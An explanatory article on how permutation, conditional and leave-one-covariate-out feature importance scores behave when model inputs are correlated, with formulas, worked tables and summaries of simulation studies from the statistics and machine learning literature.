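# Grouped and individual feature importance when inputs are correlated

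## What a feature importance score measures

A feature importance score measures how much a predictive model depends on one of its inputs. Statisticians usually call an input a variable and machine learning researchers call it a feature, but both mean one column of the data from which the model predicts. People compute these scores to explain a model too complicated to understand directly, or to decide which measurements are worth paying for. The scores are fairly easy to interpret when the variables are only weakly related, but in most real data they are strongly related.

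A worked example from the Python library scikit-learn, *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, shows what can go wrong. The developers trained a model on records of 569 breast tumours, 357 benign and 212 malignant. *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)* (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1995) describes the records, which cover ten properties of the cell nuclei in a sample from each tumour, such as radius, perimeter, area and texture. Each property appears as a mean, a standard error and a "worst" value (the mean of the three largest), which makes 30 variables.

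The model got about 97% of the diagnoses right on tumours held back from training, compared with about 63% for calling every tumour benign. The developers then shuffled the values in one column at a time and measured the accuracy again. On the training data, the largest drop for any column was 0.012, or about five tumours out of 426. On the held-back tumours, the changes looked like chance. Tested this way, all 30 variables appear unimportant, but the developers note that "some feature must be important", since the model does much better than calling every tumour benign.

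### Models, loss and test data

A predictive model is a function $f$ that takes the values of the variables in one row, $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$, and returns a prediction of the outcome $Y$, here benign or malignant. Training means choosing $f$ using rows with known outcomes. The tumour model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort rows by a series of yes-or-no splits on single variables. Each tree uses its own random sample of the rows and considers only a few randomly chosen variables at each split. The forest combines the trees' votes into its prediction.

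Loss is the number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For a numerical outcome the usual choice is the mean squared error over $n$ rows:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - f(x_i)\right)^2$$

For classification, the simplest loss is the share of rows the model gets wrong, so a 0.012 fall in accuracy is a 0.012 rise in loss. If scrambling a column cuts the forest's votes for "malignant" from 95 to 60, the prediction stays the same and so does the accuracy. Another loss might reflect the change in votes, and scikit-learn's user guide page *Permutation feature importance* warns that different measures can give significantly different scores, especially when one class is much rarer than the other.

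Analysts want to know a model's expected loss, which is its average loss over every row the same source could produce. They estimate it on test data, which was not used in training, because a flexible model can fit noise in its training data and perform better there than on new data. Likewise, an importance score computed on training data reflects what the model learned to rely on, while one computed on test data reflects what helps it predict new cases. A variable that scores high on training data and zero on test data may be a source of overfitting.

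### Correlation and interaction

Two variables are correlated when knowing one helps to predict the other. The usual measure, the Pearson coefficient, is the covariance of the two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Many variables in the tumour data are highly correlated because a nucleus with a large radius also has a long perimeter and a large area. *Comparing supervised and semi-supervised Machine Learning Models on Diagnosing Breast Cancer* plots the "worst" values of these three variables against each other, and each pair rises together along a line.

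Pairwise correlations can miss dependence among three or more variables. For example, Wolberg and colleagues define the compactness of a nucleus as its squared perimeter divided by its area, minus one. Perimeter and area together therefore determine compactness exactly, whatever its correlation with either one alone. Statisticians call this wider condition, in which some variables nearly determine another, multicollinearity. The result is redundancy, meaning that several variables carry the same information about the outcome and one can stand in for another.

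Two or more variables interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the effect is entirely an interaction. The outcome of tossing two fair coins is 1 if exactly one lands heads and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together predict it perfectly. A model that has learned the rule makes no errors, and it is wrong half the time if one coin's recorded results are shuffled.

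### Permutation importance, step by step

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) proposed scoring a variable by shuffling its values and measuring how much the forest's error rate rises. Each tree in a forest grows from a random sample that leaves out some rows, which can then serve as test data. Breiman shuffled one variable's values among each tree's left-out rows, ran the rows down the tree and saved the resulting classifications. He then took the majority vote across trees for each row and compared the error rate with the rate before shuffling. The score was the percentage increase.

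Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, removed the dependence on trees. They shuffle the inputs of the finished model instead of the inputs of each tree, so the method works for any $f$ at all. The procedure is short:

1. Take a trained model and a set of rows with their outcomes, and compute the loss.
2. Shuffle column $j$ across the rows. Leave the other columns and the outcomes where they are.
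3. Compute the loss of the same model, without any retraining, on the altered rows.
4. Subtract the loss in step 1 from the loss in step 3. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average, since any single shuffle is partly luck.

Permutation importance is the quantity that this procedure estimates:

$$\text{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j})\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(X)\right)\right]$$

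Here $L$ is the loss, $X_{-j}$ is all the variables except the one under study, and $\tilde{X}_j$ is a shuffled copy of that variable, with the same values but no connection to the rest of the row. The first term is the expected loss after shuffling, and the second is the expected loss before shuffling.

Suppose a trained model predicts daily bicycle rentals, in hundreds, as twice the temperature minus half the wind speed. The table applies this model to four invented days, and its last three columns show the effect of swapping temperatures between days.

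| Day | Temperature | Wind | Rentals | Prediction | Squared error | Shuffled temperature | New prediction | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 20 | 35 | 361 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 29 | 30 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 81 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 17 | 15 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 324 |
| 4 | 25 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 900 |
| Mean | | | | | 1.5 | | | 416.5 |

For this one shuffle, the importance of temperature is 416.5 − 1.5 = 415. Shuffling the wind speeds instead, into the order 20, 10, 10, 30, raises the loss to 59, so the importance of wind speed is 59 − 1.5 = 57.5.

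A model that ignored the weather and predicted the average number of rentals every day would have a mean squared error of about 137. The model with scrambled temperatures in the table has an error three times as large. Shuffling a variable is therefore different from removing it, because the model still applies its formula to the wrong values, which can increase the error more than leaving the variable out.

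The scores therefore cannot be read as shares of a total. The scikit-learn user guide reports a linear model of diabetes progression with an $R^2$ of 0.356 on held-out patients ($R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for). The four highest permutation scores, measured as the fall in $R^2$, are 0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056. They add up to 0.524, well above the model's $R^2$.

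Fisher and colleagues prefer to divide the two losses instead of subtracting them. A ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles when the variable is replaced with noise, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not depend on the variable. The ratio can fall below 1 if, for instance, the model treats a variable as raising the outcome when it actually lowers it, so noise reduces the loss. The ratio needs careful interpretation for very accurate models. In the bicycle table it is about 278, mostly because the original loss was so small.

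### Three ways of taking a variable away

Shuffling is one way to remove what a variable contributes. The R package *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) implements shuffling and two other methods.

Plain shuffling breaks the variable's link to the outcome and to every other variable. When variables are correlated, this produces rows unlike anything in the training data, such as a tumour whose nuclei have a large radius and a tiny perimeter, and the model has to make predictions for them. Conditional importance avoids this by replacing each value with one that is plausible given the other variables in the same row. This keeps whatever the other variables can predict and randomizes only the rest. A third method, LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), deletes the column, retrains the model and compares the new model's loss with the old one's. It requires an extra round of training for every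 variable, which takes a lot of computation when the model is large.

The choice of replacement values affects scores even in a simple simulation. Burk and colleagues generated 5,000 rows in which the outcome was $2x_1 + x_3$ plus a little noise. Another variable, $x_2$, had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but no effect of its own. With a random forest and plain shuffling, $x_1$ scored 6.67, $x_3$ scored 1.82 and $x_2$ scored 0.15. When they used replacement values that respected the correlations, the score of $x_1$ fell to 3.06 and that of $x_2$ fell to 0.004, which was not significantly different from zero. The score of $x_3$ barely changed, at 1.87, because $x_3$ is not correlated with the other variables.

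### Model reliance and added information

Both scores for $x_2$ are correct, even though the conditional one is lower. The forest used $x_2$ a little as a stand-in for $x_1$, and plain shuffling detected that use. Once $x_1$ is available, $x_2$ adds no information about the outcome, and the conditional score reflects that. The two scores reflect different quantities, model reliance and added information. Model reliance is how much a particular trained model $f$ uses a variable. Added information is how much the variable contributes about the outcome beyond what the other variables already supply. It is a property of the data, although in practice analysts have to estimate it through a model.

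Breiman had already found this gap in data on diabetes diagnoses (a different set from the one above). Shuffling made variable 2 look by far the most important, with variable 8 next. A forest with all the variables had an error rate of 23.1%, and a forest with variable 2 alone had 29.7%. Adding variable 8 to variable 2 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6, which ranked lower, reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman's explanation was that variable 8 repeats part of the information in variable 2. In the extreme case of two identical informative variables, a forest picks each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount. Both then look important, even though a model that has one gains nothing from the other.

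A model can even rely on a variable that carries no information about the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a case with an outcome $Y$ that is pure noise with variance 1, a variable $x_1$ unrelated to it, and an exact copy $x_2$. The model is $f = x_1 - x_2$. The two terms cancel, so the model always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction here, and its expected squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ breaks the cancellation and raises the expected error to 3, so a useless variable gets an importance of 2. A linear model they trained on simulated data learned a similar term, $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, for two nearly identical variables unrelated to the outcome.

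A poor model may also ignore a variable that a better one would use. Shuffling that variable does not worsen the model's predictions, so it gets an importance score of zero even though it is useful. This is why scikit-learn's guide recommends checking that a model predicts well before computing importances from it.

Dropping a variable and retraining comes closer to measuring the information the variable adds, but the score no longer describes the original model. Fisher and colleagues point out that the score depends on two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the variable. They call it algorithm reliance because the two models share only the training procedure.

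The right quantity depends on the decision the analyst has to make. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor with a model that predicts a disease from a panel of biomarkers. If the doctor wants to know whether the laboratory can stop measuring one of them, the relevant quantity is added information, and a biomarker strongly associated with the disease can add little information. Someone checking whether the model would break if a sensor failed needs reliance instead. Ewald and colleagues also trained a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals, with an $R^2$ of 0.90, and scored its variables both by shuffling and by retraining. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 made the top six by both methods, but in different orders, so treating either ranking as the only correct one would be a mistake.

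In the tumour data, Wolberg and colleagues reached an estimated accuracy of 97.5% with just three of the 30 variables: worst area, worst smoothness and mean texture. The other 27 could have added very little to those three. The scikit-learn forest may still have used some of the 27, because a forest that considers random subsets of the variables tends to spread its splits across correlated ones.

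Engineers at Pinterest apply this distinction to recommendation models with thousands of variables. Their system, *FORTE* (2026), uses permutation importance to measure reliance, and they don't claim that it measures conditional importance. They run a live experiment before permanently removing a variable.

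## How shuffling one variable at a time divides credit

The forest in the tumour example predicted well although each of its variables scored close to zero. In *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) showed how this can happen in a model simple enough to solve exactly. They derived a formula for the permutation importance of a variable that has substitutes in the data. The formula gives the amount of credit the variable loses because of its substitutes, and most of that credit disappears instead of going to another variable.

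### The score in an additive model

An additive model is a sum of separate effects, one for each variable, with no interactions:

$$Y = f_1(X_1) + \dots + f_p(X_p) + \varepsilon$$

The term $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero whatever the values of the variables. Suppose a trained model has learned every $f_j$ exactly, so noise is its only source of error.

Shuffling variable $j$ puts another row's value, $X'_j$, in place of $X_j$. The other terms stay as they were, so the prediction error in that row goes from $\varepsilon$ to

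$$\varepsilon + f_j(X_j) - f_j(X'_j)$$

The new loss is the average of this error squared, and it has three parts. One is the average of $\varepsilon^2$, which is the loss before shuffling and drops out in the subtraction. Another is twice the average of $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the two $f_j$ values, which is zero because the noise averages zero whatever the variables are. That leaves the average squared difference between $f_j(X_j)$ and $f_j(X'_j)$. These are independent draws from the same distribution, so their difference averages zero and its variance is the sum of two equal variances:

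$$\text{PFI}_j = 2\,\text{Var}\left[f_j(X_j)\right]$$

A variable therefore scores high if its term changes the model's predictions a lot, and low if its term is nearly flat. Half of the score is the error from losing the correct value, and the other half is the error from having a wrong value in its place.

### How correlation enters

Correlations affect how much weight the best model gives each variable during training, but they don't appear in the formula. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann gives the example of a forest that predicts heart attacks partly from a person's body weight yesterday. Adding today's body weight splits the importance between the two columns.

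Gregorutti and colleagues calculated the effect for variables and an outcome that are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. The best model is then linear, with a weight $\alpha_j$ for each variable, and the importance of variable $j$ is $2\alpha_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j)$. Suppose that each of $p$ variables has variance 1, that every pair has the same correlation $c$, and that every variable has the same covariance $t$ with the outcome. (Covariance is the average product of two variables' distances from their means.) By symmetry, every variable gets the same weight $\alpha$. The best linear model has to reproduce each variable's covariance with the outcome, which gives one equation:

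$$t = \alpha + (p-1)\,c\,\alpha$$

The first term on the right is the variable's own contribution. The rest comes through the other $p-1$ variables, because each of them also has weight $\alpha$ and tends to move with this one. Solving for $\alpha$ gives the weight and the score:

$$\alpha = \frac{t}{1-c+pc}, \qquad \text{PFI}_j = 2\left(\frac{t}{1-c+pc}\right)^2$$

A larger $c$ or $p$ increases the part that comes through the other variables, so $\alpha$ must shrink to keep the total at $t$. The best model spreads its weight over the substitutes, so shuffling one of them disrupts only that variable's small share of the prediction.

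The table applies the formula to groups of different sizes, with $c = 0.9$ and $t = 0.7$. Its last column is the amount of the outcome's variance that the best model accounts for with those variables.

| Variables in the group | Weight of each | Score of each | Sum of the scores | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.271 | 0.543 | 0.516 |
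| 5 | 0.152 | 0.046 | 0.232 | 0.533 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.012 | 0.118 | 0.538 |

Each of the ten variables scores 0.012, although an equal share of 0.98 would be 0.098. The score is lower because the formula squares the weight, so dividing the weight by about nine divides the score by more than eighty. The ten scores add up to about an eighth of what one variable scores alone, even though the ten together carry slightly more information than the one. Shuffling the variables together recovers the credit that is missing from the sum of their individual scores.

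### Two correlated variables and four independent ones

Gregorutti and colleagues used an example with twelve variables to show what this does to a ranking. Each variable has variance 1, and the outcome has variance 2. Variables V1 and V2 each have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. V3, V4, V5 and V6 each have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome and are independent of each other and of V1 and V2. The remaining six variables are irrelevant. (The paper calls 0.7 and 0.6 correlations, but they can only be covariances. Four independent variables that each had a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome would account for 144% of its variance.)

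| Variables | Covariance with the outcome | Weight in the best model | Individual permutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, V2 | 0.7 | 0.7 / 1.9 = 0.368 | 0.27 |
| V3, V4, V5, V6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Six irrelevant variables | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Used alone, V1 would account for 0.49 of the outcome's variance and V3 for only 0.36. The individual scores rank V3 above V1 because V1 has a substitute and V3 does not. The best model accounts for 1.96 of the outcome's variance of 2, leaving a loss of only 0.04, so poor predictions do not explain the reversal.

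The reversal begins at a correlation of about 0.17, where $0.7/(1+c)$ drops below 0.6 and V1 and V2 fall behind the independent variables. In a group of ten such variables, a correlation of 0.02 would be enough. At a correlation of 0.9, each of the ten would score 0.012, about a sixtieth of the score of V3.

### Simulations and correlation bias

The formula describes an ideal model, so Gregorutti and colleagues compared it with random forests of 1,000 trees trained on simulated data, averaging the scores over 100 runs. They first varied the correlation between two variables from 0 to 1. They then held the correlation at 0.5 and increased the number of correlated variables from 2 to 62, which lowers the formula's value from 0.44 to 0.001. The forests' scores followed the predicted curves in both tests.

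*Permutation Feature Importance for Correlated Variables*, a master's thesis by Ableidinger (2025), independently checked the formula using forests and ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights). Two variables each had a covariance of 0.5 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The formula gives each an importance of 0.139, and both kinds of model averaged 0.14 over 100 repetitions. Without the correlation, each variable would have scored 0.5.

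Toloşi and Lengauer had found this pattern in experiments in 2011 and named it correlation bias. They observed that the most informative variables, if correlated, do not necessarily score higher than less informative ones, and that scores depend on the size of the correlated group. The formula accounts for both observations. The name is awkward because, as Gregorutti and colleagues note, the effect is not a bias in the statistical sense. The score correctly measures model reliance, since a model that spreads its weight over ten variables relies very little on any one of them.

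The same pattern appears in real data that the formula was not meant for. *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026) classifies objects from two sky surveys. Three measures of an object's size and shape scored 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005 when shuffled one at a time, a total of 0.0007, but 0.0021 when shuffled together.

### When correlation raises a score

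Individual scores rise when the correlation is negative. If V1 and V2 were the only variables and their correlation were −0.5 instead of 0.9, each would have a weight of 1.4 and a score of 3.92, four times the 0.98 it would score with no correlation. Both variables raise the outcome, but when one is high the other tends to be low, so their effects partly cancel and each variable's covariance with the outcome understates its effect. Gregorutti and colleagues explain that as the correlation approaches −1, the model needs both variables, and shuffling either one causes a large error.

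Positive correlation can raise scores too, if the variables differ in their covariance with the outcome. In one of Ableidinger's simulations, two variables had covariances of 0.5 and 0.1 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With ridge regression, their scores were 9.3 and 6.79, although the outcome's variance was 1. Ableidinger called the second score "questionably high" and concluded that permutation importance should not be used with correlated variables.

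However, the scores match the theory. The best weights here are 2.16 and −1.84, which give scores of 9.31 and 6.79. The model predicts from the small difference between two nearly equal variables, which accounts for 89% of the outcome's variance, and shuffling either variable destroys that difference. A forest trained on the same kind of data scored the variables at 4.56 and 2.96, so the scores' size also depends on the type of model.

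A score can fall and then rise as the correlation grows. Ableidinger gave two variables covariances of 0.7 and 0.3 with the outcome. The ridge score of the weaker variable was 0.18 with no correlation, 0.02 at a correlation of 0.3, 0.01 at 0.5 and 0.28 at 0.7. Its weight in the best model reaches zero at a correlation of 0.43, where its link to the outcome comes entirely from its correlation with the stronger variable. Beyond that point the weight becomes increasingly negative, which raises the score. It is therefore safe to assume that correlation hides importance only when the variables have similar values and similar relations to the outcome.

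### Where the formula stops applying

In 2013 nobody had proved that a forest's scores converge to the formula when the variables are correlated. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, proved it for additive functions, provided that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. (MDA, mean decrease accuracy, is another name for permutation importance in forests.)

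They also found that software packages do not all estimate the same quantity. One version, available in the R package randomForestSRC, shuffles separately for each tree and then averages the trees' predictions. The wrong values average out, leaving only the error from losing the correct value, so the score converges to half of the usual one. V1 would score 0.14 and V3 0.36, so the order would not change.

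The formula fails when variables interact. Bénard and colleagues show that if the variables are also correlated, the score gains an extra term that grows with the dependence between variables and has no clear interpretation. In their example, the outcome depends on the product of $X_1$ and $X_2$ when $X_3$ is positive and on the product of $X_4$ and $X_5$ when it is negative. The correlation is 0.9 in the first pair and 0.6 in the second. Leaving out $X_1$ would leave an additional 7% of the outcome's variance unexplained, and leaving out $X_4$ an additional 10%. The corresponding permutation scores, scaled to match these percentages if the variables were independent, are 64% and 21%, so the more strongly correlated variable gets the higher score even though leaving it out loses less.

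A model also has to estimate the additive function well, which is hard with many correlated variables and few rows. Bénard and colleagues simulated 200 variables in five groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. Only one variable per group affected the outcome. The formula gives the variable with the largest effect a score of 0.45, as a share of the outcome's variance, but a forest trained on 1,000 rows gave it 0.048. The next seven variables in the ranking were from the same group and had no effect. With Breiman's version of the score, the five variables that affected the outcome were never the top five.

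According to *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), many importance scores tend to spread credit this way, not only permutation importance. In its simulations with uneven correlations, a score computed from the trees' splits was highest for variables with no effect.

Altmann's simulation shows an error in the other direction. The outcome was the sum of four variables plus a little noise, and only two of the variables were correlated. Each variable has a weight of 1 whatever the correlation, so the formula gives all four the same score. A linear model scored them almost equally. A random forest ranked the correlated pair above the other two once the pair's correlation passed 0.5, probably because shuffling produced combinations of values absent from the training data.

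No equally simple formula exists for classification, where shuffling a variable raises the error rate only if it changes predicted classes. Gregorutti and colleagues considered a model that is additive in the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities. Measuring the change in log-odds instead of errors gives $2\,\text{Var}[f_j(X_j)]$ again. But they could not easily express that quantity in terms of correlations, and they considered it less relevant because errors are what matter in classification. Their evidence for classifiers comes from experiments.

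### Recomputing the scores after each removal

People often use importance scores to shorten a list of variables by repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring one. One-off elimination computes the scores once, with all the variables present, and removes variables from lowest score to highest. Recursive elimination trains a new model and recomputes the scores after each removal.

In the twelve-variable example, both methods first remove the six irrelevant variables. V1 and V2 now have the lowest scores, so they next remove one of the two, say V2. One-off elimination then removes V1, because its old score of 0.27 is still the lowest. Recursive elimination retrains the model first. V1 no longer has a substitute, so its weight rises from 0.368 to 0.7 and its score from 0.27 to 0.98. This is above the 0.72 of the independent variables, so V1 stays until the end.

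With four variables left, the recursive method keeps V1 and three independent variables, and the best model's loss is 0.43. The one-off method keeps the four independent variables and has a loss of 0.56. The gap of 0.13 remains down to a single variable.

Gregorutti and colleagues compared recursive elimination with one-off elimination in five simulated experiments, each repeated 100 times. With no limit on the number of variables kept, the two methods had about the same error. When each kept only five, recursive elimination did clearly better in three of the experiments. One of these had four groups of 15 highly correlated variables, ten weaker independent variables and 430 irrelevant ones. In that experiment, recursive elimination misclassified 21% of the test cases and one-off elimination 27%. The methods did about equally well in the other two. One had only small correlations, and the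 other was so hard that both methods were wrong about 46% of the time.

The difference was larger on satellite images. Each row held the brightness of nine neighbouring pixels in four spectral bands, giving 36 variables, and the task was to identify the type of land at the central pixel. With five variables, the error rate was 13% for recursive elimination and 48% for one-off elimination. In 100 runs of the one-off ranking, none of the nine variables from one band ever ranked in the top ten. An earlier comparison by Svetnik and colleagues had favoured the one-off method, but it used a single real data set and did not examine correlation.

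The original method in the R package varSelRF computes importance only once. The comparison in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* instead recomputes it at each step, on the grounds that this works better with correlated variables.

Recursive elimination suits someone who wants a short list of variables that predicts well. Bénard and colleagues distinguish this aim from finding every influential variable for experts to study. V2 is as informative as V1 and may measure a different physical quantity, so it belongs on the experts' list, but recursive elimination removes it early. Which of the two it removes is a matter of chance.

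The method can also fail when correlated groups are very large. Darst, Malecki and Engelman (2018), in *Using recursive feature elimination in random forest to account for correlated variables*, applied it to 356,341 genetic variables from 680 people. The data included five genetic variants with simulated effects on how blood fats responded to a drug. Removing the lowest-scoring 3% of variables in each round took 324 forests and about 148 hours, compared with six hours for a single forest.

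The variant on chromosome 6, which had few close correlates, rose from the 96th percentile of the ranking to above the 99th. The variants on chromosomes 8 and 10, which had many, fell from the 86th and 99th percentiles to the 6th and 7th. The formula suggests that they fell because every member of a large group scores close to zero, so cutting thousands of variables at a time can remove the whole group before one member is left to receive the group's weight. The first forest also explained none of the outcome's variance on the rows left out of training, so the early rounds removed variables using scores from a model that could not predict the outcome.

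## Conditional and refitted scores for single variables

Shuffling can also give a correlated variable too much credit. The formula in the last section assumes that the model has learned the true function everywhere, so it doesn't matter which rows shuffling creates. A real model has learned the function only where it had data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status labels men as pregnant as often as women, so the model has to extrapolate, which means predicting for combinations of values that the training data do not contain.

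### How extrapolation inflates a score

Hooker and colleagues tested the effect on simulated data, where they knew each variable's true weight. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. Variables $x_1$ to $x_5$ had a weight of 1, $x_6$ had a weight of 0, and the last four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The variables were independent except for $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation the researchers could change. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows, ranked the variables by permutation importance and averaged the ranks over 50 simulations.

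With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the variables by weight. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear models kept that order, but the forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the other three variables with a weight of 1, and often above the variable with a weight of 1.2.

The scores of V1 and V2 in the running example fell when the two were correlated, but here the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise. In that example, Gregorutti and colleagues fixed each variable's covariance with the outcome, so a higher correlation meant smaller weights. Here, Hooker and colleagues fixed the weights, so the formula gives $x_1$ to $x_5$ the same score at any correlation, and the higher rank of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is an error. In a variant where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had weights of 0.8, more data removed the error if the correlation was weak, but if it was strong, the error shrank and was still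 there at 5,000 rows.

A smaller experiment shows where the error comes from. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ had no effect on it but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. In the 200 training rows, the two variables were usually both low or both high. Shuffling $x_2$ creates rows with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, where there are almost no data. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same box as the new row. Some of the boxes that reach into this region contain rows where both variables are high, and others contain rows where both are low. The forest's prediction there depends on $x_2$ as well as $x_1$, so shuffling $x_2$ raises the loss. Neural networks have a different problem. The predictions of 100 networks trained by Hooker and colleagues varied much more away from the data, which also inflates the scores.

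These are errors only if the aim is to learn about the true relationship. Hooker and colleagues set aside the case of an auditor who takes the model as given and wants to summarize its behaviour.

### Irrelevant variables that stand in for relevant ones

Extrapolation is only one reason a correlated variable can score high in a forest. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that trees also tend to split on correlated variables, so the model does use them.

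Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) studied this preference and its effect on the scores in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, using twelve variables. The first four had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The others were independent, and three of them had weights of −5, −5 and −2. Although $x_4$ had no effect, its correlation with the outcome was about 0.79, compared with −0.36 for $x_5$, which had a weight of −5. Because a tree's first split considers variables one at a time, $x_4$ looks like a strong candidate for it.

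Over 500 simulated data sets, $x_4$ scored higher than the independent variables that also had a weight of 0. The scores came closer to the weights when each split was chosen from eight candidate variables instead of one, because $x_4$ could then be compared directly with the variables it was a proxy for.

Nicodemus and colleagues think this behaviour can be useful. In genetic studies, correlated markers usually lie close together on a chromosome, so a cluster of high scores can point to the region containing the cause. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter about the vocabulary of random forests, calls such scores "not outright wrong" but warns that they may surprise people used to regression coefficients.

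A small excess in the scores of correlated variables can cause many false selections when the scores are used to choose variables. When none of the twelve variables affected the outcome, Nicodemus and colleagues found an excess of only about 0.014 in the scores of the correlated ones. But *ShadowVIMP* reports that in this setting the selection method Boruta wrongly selected up to 37% of the correlated variables, and another method, rfvimptest, selected 32%. Both methods shuffle columns one at a time to estimate what a useless variable would score. The shuffled columns lose their correlation and score zero on average, so even a slight excess in the originals can look like a real effect.

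### Conditional shuffling

One repair is conditional importance, which allows only replacement values that fit the rest of the row. Strobl and colleagues compute it inside each tree. The tree's cut points on the other variables divide the rows into cells, and the method shuffles the variable only within each cell. Rows in the same cell have similar values of the other variables, so exchanging values between them rarely creates an impossible combination. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, made the method's threshold adjustable. The threshold sets how closely another variable must be associated with the shuffled one before the method uses it to form cells. Raising it makes the score less strictly conditional and closer to plain permutation importance.

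A version that works for any model uses residuals:

1. Train a second model to predict variable $j$ from all the other variables.
2. In each row, subtract the prediction from the actual value. This residual is the part of the variable that the others do not predict.
3. Shuffle the residuals across the rows, and add each one to the prediction for its new row.
4. Compute the original model's loss on the altered rows, and subtract its loss on the original rows.

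In the running example, the best prediction of V1 from V2 is 0.9 times V2. If both are 2 in some row, the prediction is 1.8 and the residual is 0.2. If shuffling replaces that residual with −0.5, the new value of V1 is 1.3, which is plausible when V2 is 2. Plain shuffling could have changed V1 to −2.

The residual method assumes that the residuals have the same distribution whatever the values of the other variables. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, note that this holds for jointly normal variables but is restrictive in general. For example, if V1 varied more when V2 was high, the shuffle could still create implausible rows. *Exploring the neuromagnetic signatures of cognitive decline*, a study of brain recordings from people with mild cognitive impairment, applied the method with ridge regression as the second model.

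*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes further versions that first transform the variables towards a normal distribution, and reports that these reduce or eliminate extrapolation. Cynthia Rudin, a co-author, also co-wrote the earlier paper by Fisher and colleagues on plain shuffling.

All these methods require a model of how the variables depend on each other, which is why Hooker and colleagues subtitled their paper "There Is No Free Variable Importance". The extra work limited Nicodemus and colleagues to computing Strobl's conditional scores on only 500 of their 2,000 rows.

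### Refitting without the variable

The other fix is LOCO (leave one covariate out), which retrains the model without the variable, so neither the original model nor the retrained one has to predict for a row that could not occur. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, trace the name to a 2018 paper by Lei and colleagues.

In a linear model the score has a simple formula. Suppose that

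$$Y = \beta X + \theta Z + \varepsilon$$

where $X$ is the variable under study and $Z$ is the rest. Split $X$ into the best prediction of it from $Z$, written $\nu(Z)$, and a remainder $\delta$ that $Z$ cannot predict. Without $X$, the best model still has $Z$, so it can predict $\beta\,\nu(Z) + \theta Z$. Its error is $\beta\delta + \varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon$ for the full model. The rise in mean squared error is therefore

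$$\text{LOCO} = \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\delta)$$

This is the squared weight times the variance of $X$ that the other variables leave unexplained.

Conditional shuffling replaces $\delta$ with the remainder from another row, $\delta'$, so the error becomes $\varepsilon + \beta(\delta - \delta')$ and the score is $2\beta^2\,\text{Var}(\delta)$. This is twice the refitted score, for the same reason that the plain permutation score has a factor of two. Du and colleagues prove that this ratio of two holds for any function, linear or not, if the loss is squared error and the models are the best possible. Hooker and colleagues had published a similar result, but Du and colleagues think it is missing a factor of one half. Under other losses, the two scores can differ in other ways.

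In the running example, V1 has a weight of 0.368, and V2 leaves $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ of its variance unexplained. V1's refitted score is therefore $0.368^2 \times 0.19$, or about 0.026. This matches the earlier table, where one of the two variables accounts for 0.490 of the outcome's variance and both account for 0.516. V1's conditional score is 0.052. V3 has no substitute, so its refitted score is 0.36, about 14 times that of V1, whereas with plain shuffling it scored less than three times as much. In a group of ten variables like V1 and V2, each would have a refitted score of 0.0007.

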